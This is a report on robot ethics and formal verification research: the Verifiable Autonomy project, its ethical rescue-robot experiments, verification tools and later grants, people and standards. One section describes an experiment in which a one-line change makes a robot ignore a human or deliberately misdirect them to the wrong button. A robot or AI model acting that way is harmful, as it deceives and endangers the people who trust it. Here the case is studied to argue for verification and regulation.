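Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), replaced the number with explicit rules. They wrote the decision-making part as a BDI agent in Python, a language roboticists already use. A simulator predicts the result of each task the ordinary controller proposes. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner suggests three points where the robot could intercept the human. The agent then compares all the options, and an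 "ethical black box" records the agent's beliefs and the rules it applied, so that people can later check why it acted as it did.

The researchers used the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the rules. Under these laws, a robot must protect humans, obey them unless this would harm a human, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws. The researchers chose the laws because they are familiar and have a clear order of priority, but did not recommend them for real robots.

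They tested the robot in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one "dangerous" object and one safe one:

- When its goal was the dangerous object and nobody had ordered it there, it went to the safe object.
- When the "human" ordered it to the dangerous object, it obeyed.
- When the "human" walked towards the danger, it stepped in, although this put the robot itself at risk.
- When the "human" had ordered it to the dangerous object and was also walking there, it stopped the "human" first and then obeyed.

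In a fifth experiment, they added a rule that favoured interception points where the robot would have longer to wait for the "human". The robot then met the "human" on its path. Previously, it had arrived from the side because its simulator misjudged walking times. They reported one representative trial of each experiment, which demonstrates the design but gives no success rate to compare with the 58% of 2014. The task was also easy, because the robot walked twice as fast as the "human".

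For the proof, a translator automatically turned the Python agent into a Java model for AJPF. The researchers expressed each law as a property of the agent's choice. For the second law, they proved that the agent passes over a task that better obeys the human only if that task would put the human in more danger. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each law took less than a minute to check. With three, the researchers gave up on the check after a week.

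Part of the trouble was that AJPF was also checking impossible cases, in which task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Once the researchers ruled out these cases, the three-task proofs succeeded, but the model had 1,708,076 states and proving each law took between 64 and 77 hours.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. In their rescue experiments, however, the agent compared five (the two objects and the three interception points), so the proofs do not directly cover those experiments. Because the agent compares options in pairs, it would be surprising if it broke the laws with five options but never with three, but this needs an argument that the paper does not give. The researchers describe the result as what they believe to be the first formally verified ethical robot, "in a simple laboratory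 test scenario", though they verified only a model of its decision-making and tested the simulator and planner experimentally.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had meanwhile objected to the whole enterprise in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, arguing that anyone who can build an ethical robot can easily build an unethical one. To help people, a robot must predict what they will do and know what they want, and it can use the same knowledge against them.

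They demonstrated this with two Naos and a guessing game. One, playing a human, walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward. The other knew the answer. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either one, and the "human" would follow its advice. Its software predicted where both robots would end up and calculated how good this was for the human (q_h) and for the robot (q_e). It then chose the option with the highest total value, q. The researchers changed only the line that defined q:

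| Definition | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| q = q_h | Pointed out the right button when the "human" was heading for the wrong one |
| q = q_e | Went to the right button itself and ignored the "human" |
| q = −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button when the "human" was heading for the right one |

The experiment shows convincingly how little needs to change, though the change was small partly because the researchers had programmed the "human" to trust the robot. The argument also applies beyond ethical robots, since any machine that predicts people's movements to avoid them could use those predictions to hit them.

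Formal verification is only a partial answer. A check like the one Bremner and colleagues ran would expose the third robot, because it would find cases where the robot chose a worse outcome for the human than it had to. But a manufacturer who wanted such a robot would have no reason to run the check or publish the result. Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical safeguard, requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted it would stop a determined designer. They concluded that preventing misuse needs laws and regulation. They still favoured building ethical robots, and Winfield likewise judged that the benefits far outweigh the ethical hazards, although the hazard discussed there was that people might come to think such robots deserve rights.

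### Probability and learning at Sheffield

Sheffield approached probability by simplifying the agent. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) considered AJPF too slow, so they designed LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent), a simpler kind of BDI agent whose program a tool can translate directly into a model for PRISM. LISA treats goals as a kind of belief. It also responds to every new event in the same reasoning cycle, so the model needs no extra states to track pending events.

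The programmer supplies the probabilities, such as how likely an action is to succeed and how many cycles this usually takes. Izzo and colleagues proved that if every plan has a different trigger, the agent is a Markov chain, a system in which the present state determines the probability of each possible next state. PRISM can then calculate the chance that, say, a mission succeeds. If several plans share a trigger, PRISM calculates the lowest and highest chance across all the choices the agent could make. While running, the agent can also use the model to compare plans before choosing one.

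This was close to what Liverpool had hoped for when it proposed replacing perfect sensors with probabilities, but the answers are only as accurate as the probabilities the programmer enters. It is also unclear how much credit belongs to Verifiable Autonomy, because the project's *Publications* lists the paper among its outputs but the paper acknowledges a different EPSRC grant.

Qu, Smyrnakis and Veres (2016), in *SMCL*, studied learning in robots that must coordinate with little or no communication. Each robot watches the others, estimates their next actions and picks its best response. Researchers had usually judged such methods by simulation or by proving that they work in the long run. People deploying a robot team at a disaster site need to know how likely the methods are to work within a few rounds.

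The paper's simplest example shows how learning can fail. Two players each choose between two actions, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. They use fictitious play, a standard method in which each player counts the other's past actions and assumes that the more frequent ones are more likely. With the example's starting estimates, the players have an 82% chance of making different first choices. If they do, each switches to match what the other has just done, so they differ again. The new counts make both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever without their choices ever matching.

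SMCL, the group's model checker, represents every possible course of such a game as a Markov chain and keeps the chain small by merging states that lead to the same behaviour. It then computes the probability that the players have settled on a good joint choice after a given number of rounds. An engineer can use it to compare fictitious play with variants that give recent actions more weight, and choose the best one for the task. The project's learning objective had also covered new skills and plans, but the players in SMCL learn only to predict one another, and their available actions never change.

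## After the grant: where the people, tools and ideas went, 2019–2026

Eight months after Liverpool's grant ended, Fisher summed up the approach in a London talk, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (2019). He described a trustworthy robot as both reliable, meaning it works predictably, and "beneficial", meaning it is trying to help people and not harm them. He thought formal verification could provide evidence for both, especially the second, because a BDI agent's intentions can be inspected. The slides still listed him at Liverpool, but within about a year he and Dennis had moved to the University of Manchester, where they did most of the work that followed.

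### The people

Dennis had spent 13 years on short-term research contracts when she became a lecturer at Liverpool in 2019. Her online CV, *L. A. Dennis*, lists four successive projects there from 2006, ending with Verifiable Autonomy. She became a senior lecturer at Manchester in 2020, and her university page now lists her as a Reader, the rank below professor. She leads Manchester's autonomy and verification group, whose six members include Fisher and Clare Dixon, according to the University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification*.

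The University of Manchester lists Fisher as an honorary professor at Liverpool from 2020 to 2023, so he probably moved in 2020. According to his current web page, he spends 40% of his time on secondment to the British government, advising on robotics.

Other members of the Liverpool laboratory moved to different universities, and the group became the Autonomy and Verification Network to keep them working together. Fisher leads the network, and its universities include Manchester, Nottingham, Aberdeen, and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy.

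Winfield and Bremner both stayed in Bristol. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (March 2026) introduced Winfield as Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) and a visiting professor at York. UWE's *Mr Paul Bremner* lists Bremner as Associate Professor in Human-Robot Interaction.

AbeBooks' *Sandor M. Veres*, an author biography on a bookselling site, says that Veres directed Sheffield's Autonomous Systems Group from 2013 until 2022. It describes his 42-year career in the past tense, which suggests he has retired, but no current university page turned up to confirm this.

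McAree moved from Sheffield to Liverpool, where the University of Liverpool's *Owen McAree* lists him as a lecturer in aerospace engineering. His work on drone safety includes a peatland restoration project that in 2025 received permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, a British first. Vanderelst is an associate professor in the United States and studies how bats find their way by sound, according to the University of Cincinnati's *How do bats tell insects from leaves?* (2026). The work still uses robots, but as models of bats. Searches found no reliable page that gives a current post for Kamali or Liu. Liu's most recent paper in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is from 2016.

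### The grants that followed

Three of the successor projects began while Verifiable Autonomy was still running. All were research hubs for robots in dangerous places: RAIN for nuclear sites, ORCA for offshore energy and FAIR-SPACE for space. The University of Liverpool lists a grant for each under Fisher's name. The nuclear and offshore grants started in October 2017 and the space grant in November, and the last of the three ended in February 2022. Dennis was a co-investigator on the nuclear and space hubs. She and Fisher worked under both the old grant and the new ones for about 18 months, so the date of a paper from that period does not show which grant paid for it.

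The hubs brought the group closer to regulators. Matt Luckcuck, one of the hub researchers, led a collaboration with the Office for Nuclear Regulation on guidance meant to help developers design autonomous systems that can be verified and that provide useful evidence of safety. Verifiable Autonomy's own demonstrations had mostly taken place in laboratories and simulators.

Fisher's longest award was a personal chair from the Royal Academy of Engineering, which runs from 2019 to 2029 and continues the project's central idea. The Academy's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2019* promises formal proof that a system "will always make the safest and most ethical decisions". This goes well beyond what AJPF can establish, since its proofs cover only what an agent believes to be safest under a ranking that somebody has supplied.

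Winfield's next large grant was RoboTIPS, for which UWE Bristol records £428,068 from EPSRC for 2019–2024, more than it received for Verifiable Autonomy. Winfield and Marina Jirotka of Oxford used the grant to develop the ethical black box, which they had proposed in 2017 as a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. The idea connects the two grants, because Bremner and colleagues' rescue robot had one. UNI Global Union, an association of more than 650 trade unions, also made such recorders the second of its principles for ethical AI.

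The largest collaboration on verification was the Verifiability Node, a £3 million project launched in November 2020 as part of the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, an announcement by UKRI, the national funding body that includes EPSRC, named Mohammad Mousavi, then at Leicester, as leader, rather than Fisher or Dennis. The University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* adds Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock of York. Sheffield took part through Rob Hierons, a computer scientist, rather than Veres.

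*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) described a long-term aim of building a "verified autonomy store". Developers would submit a component, such as a route planner, and the store would check it before accepting it and again after every change. Users would receive the software together with models of it, the properties it satisfies and the evidence for them. No single method could do all this, so the researchers wanted a common mathematical framework to connect proofs, simulations, tests and monitoring of the running system. They tried their ideas on a firefighting drone and a robot arm that helps people dress.

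Liverpool's agents became one part of this larger scheme. According to the article, the researchers were expanding the framework for verifying agents' decisions to handle a greater variety of components. The article also uses Fisher's distinction between reliable and beneficial robots, and his example, the film *The Terminator*: if a robot wants to hurt people, they would prefer it to be unreliable.

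Fisher and Dennis pursued the ethical side in Computational Agent Responsibility, a project that ran from January 2022 to June 2024. Fisher led it, and the other investigators were Dennis, the Leeds philosopher Helen Beebee and A. Whittle. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* argues that labels such as "good" and "bad" are too simple for an autonomous system's decisions, and that such systems need a concept of responsibility. For example, an agent might choose its actions based on its responsibilities, and a checker might verify that it meets them. The project took up a question left open at the 2015 Austin workshop, which was whether a robot with a fixed ranking of outcomes could cope with complicated situations.

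The University of Leeds's *Computational Agent Responsibility* gives the project's value as £284,918. This is probably only Leeds's share, because the project was part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, and UKRI's (2021) call for proposals on responsibility for that programme offered between £400,000 and £700,000 each.

The most recent project is CRADLE, the Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-lasting Environments, which develops robots for work such as decommissioning nuclear plants and repairing bridges. *The University of Manchester launches new robotics research centre* (Marsh, 2023) gave its budget as £8.75 million over five years from the university, EPSRC and the engineering company Jacobs, plus contributions in kind that brought the total to £10 million. *UK funding for international robotics research centre* (Nuclear Engineering International) put Jacobs's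 share at $4.6 million of $11 million. Amentum has since replaced Jacobs (Baniqued, *CRADLE Robotics and AI*).

Fisher is CRADLE's principal investigator until August 2028, and Dennis and Dixon are among the co-investigators. CRADLE is worth about six times as much in cash as Verifiable Autonomy, but verification is only part of its remit, which also covers mechanical design, electronics and how communities and regulators deal with robots.

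### The software

The group has continued to distribute AJPF and Gwendolen since the grant ended, in a package named after the 2006 project. Version 7, *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), came out in July 2024. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a 410-page textbook on the method by Dennis and Fisher, includes full tutorials for Gwendolen, so newcomers no longer have to learn the language from research papers.

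The package also contains some of the project's results. The public code repository includes the verification software for agents written in Python, the language Bremner and colleagues used for their rescue robot, as well as a version of Gwendolen for ethical reasoning and a simple motorway simulator. Anyone can examine or reuse this code, which is unusual for a robotics project that ended seven years ago.

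Its users are harder to identify. The 2024 release shows that Manchester was still maintaining the tools five years after the grant, but no specific use of AJPF or Gwendolen in 2025 or 2026 was found. Fisher's page lists a 2025 paper on BDI agents, so the group has not abandoned the approach, though it is unclear from the title which language or checker the researchers used.

### Credit for the standards

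Universities have made larger claims about the group's influence on technical standards. The first concerns BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that BSI, the British standards body, published in 2016. In its national research assessment entry for the "Practical Verification" paper by Dennis and colleagues, Manchester calls the paper a basis for "BSI and IEEE standards efforts" and says that BS 8611 refers to it. (IEEE is an international engineering association that publishes standards.) UWE says that the *Principles of Robotics*, which Winfield helped to write, prompted BSI to form the group that drafted BS 8611.

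The two accounts are compatible, but UWE's better explains where the standard came from. UWE explains why the drafting group was formed, while Manchester reports that the group's document, BS 8611, cites a paper. A citation is weak evidence of influence, and Manchester does not say what BS 8611 cites the paper for.

Neither account credits Verifiable Autonomy. The *Principles* came out of Winfield's earlier work on robots and society, and the "Practical Verification" paper also predates the grant, so the grant funded neither.

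Winfield proposed the second standard, IEEE 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems, and chaired the group that drafted it, as the University of the West of England (UWE) confirms. IEEE accepted the proposal in 2017 and has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021. Dennis also belonged to the drafting group. According to UWE, the proposal drew on two papers by Winfield and Jirotka, one on the ethical black box and one on the ethical governance of robotics and AI. UWE lists these separately from the three papers it credits to Verifiable Autonomy. Winfield held the grant when the papers with Jirotka appeared and was then building robots whose decisions people could inspect, so the project may have influenced the standard indirectly, though UWE does not claim this in its case study.

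IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, appeared in 2024. An earlier version of Fisher's page says he was on the committee that wrote it. Neither that page nor the Verifiability Node's article says who chaired the committee. The Node also reports that it took part in designing both IEEE 7009 and IEEE 7001, although work on IEEE 7001 began three years before the Node did.

Two of the project's principal investigators have since worked on a British standard on sustainable robotics. Winfield belongs to the BSI group developing it, and Fisher has chaired BSI's committee on the subject.

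### What remains unsolved

In November 2024 Dennis, Fisher and seven other researchers from universities, companies and American government laboratories listed the problems that verification still faces. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) says that agent researchers have so far verified only "relatively simple decisions" in well-understood systems.

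One problem is deciding what to prove. Suppose a driverless car must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major roads in daylight. Measuring this directly would mean letting unverified cars drive for a very long time. With a conventional machine, engineers work out how reliable each sensor, motor and controller has to be for the whole machine to meet the target. They will need new ways of doing this for a machine that interprets what it senses and makes its own plans. Ethical and legal requirements are harder still to write down, because people expect "reasonable" behaviour and nobody has a general way to specify it. Verifiable Autonomy had set out to investigate ethical and legal requirements ten years earlier.

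Another difficulty is joining proofs about different parts of a system. For a car to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian, for example, the sensors must detect the pedestrian, the software must decide to stop, and the brakes must work. Researchers may be able to verify each part, but they describe the parts in different terms, which a claim about the whole car has to connect. The jammed wheel in the rescue example exposed the same problem, a gap between an agent's beliefs and the world.

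Situations the designers did not foresee pose another problem. A monitoring program can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a learning system might one day rerun its own tests and update its own verification, but somebody would then have to verify the part that does this.

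The paper treats verifying AI as a largely separate subject, but acknowledges that autonomous systems increasingly contain opaque AI components and that verifying their decisions "remains an unsolved problem". These components can be enormous and may keep changing, and assumptions about the data they will receive are very likely to be wrong.

Fisher gave a partial answer in his 2019 talk. He said engineers should build a robot from separate modules, formally specify how each should behave, and leave the important decisions to a rational agent. This could work well when a learned component only recognises pedestrians, since the agent still decides what to do about them. It helps much less when the learned component chooses the action itself, because that component may have no explicit beliefs, goals or plans for AJPF to examine.

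The Verifiability Node aimed to verify deep learning, among other things, so some of the group's partners were working on the problem. The former Liverpool researchers are stronger in other areas. Dennis tells prospective doctoral students that her background is not in neural networks or large language models and that she cannot supervise projects specialising in them. In a November 2025 article for Policy@Manchester, Fisher criticised the belief that "AI can solve everything" and discussed how to protect robotics from a collapse of interest in AI. His page lists a 2026 paper on verifying modular robots piece by piece, which suggests that he still prefers to contain learned components within a design that people can check.
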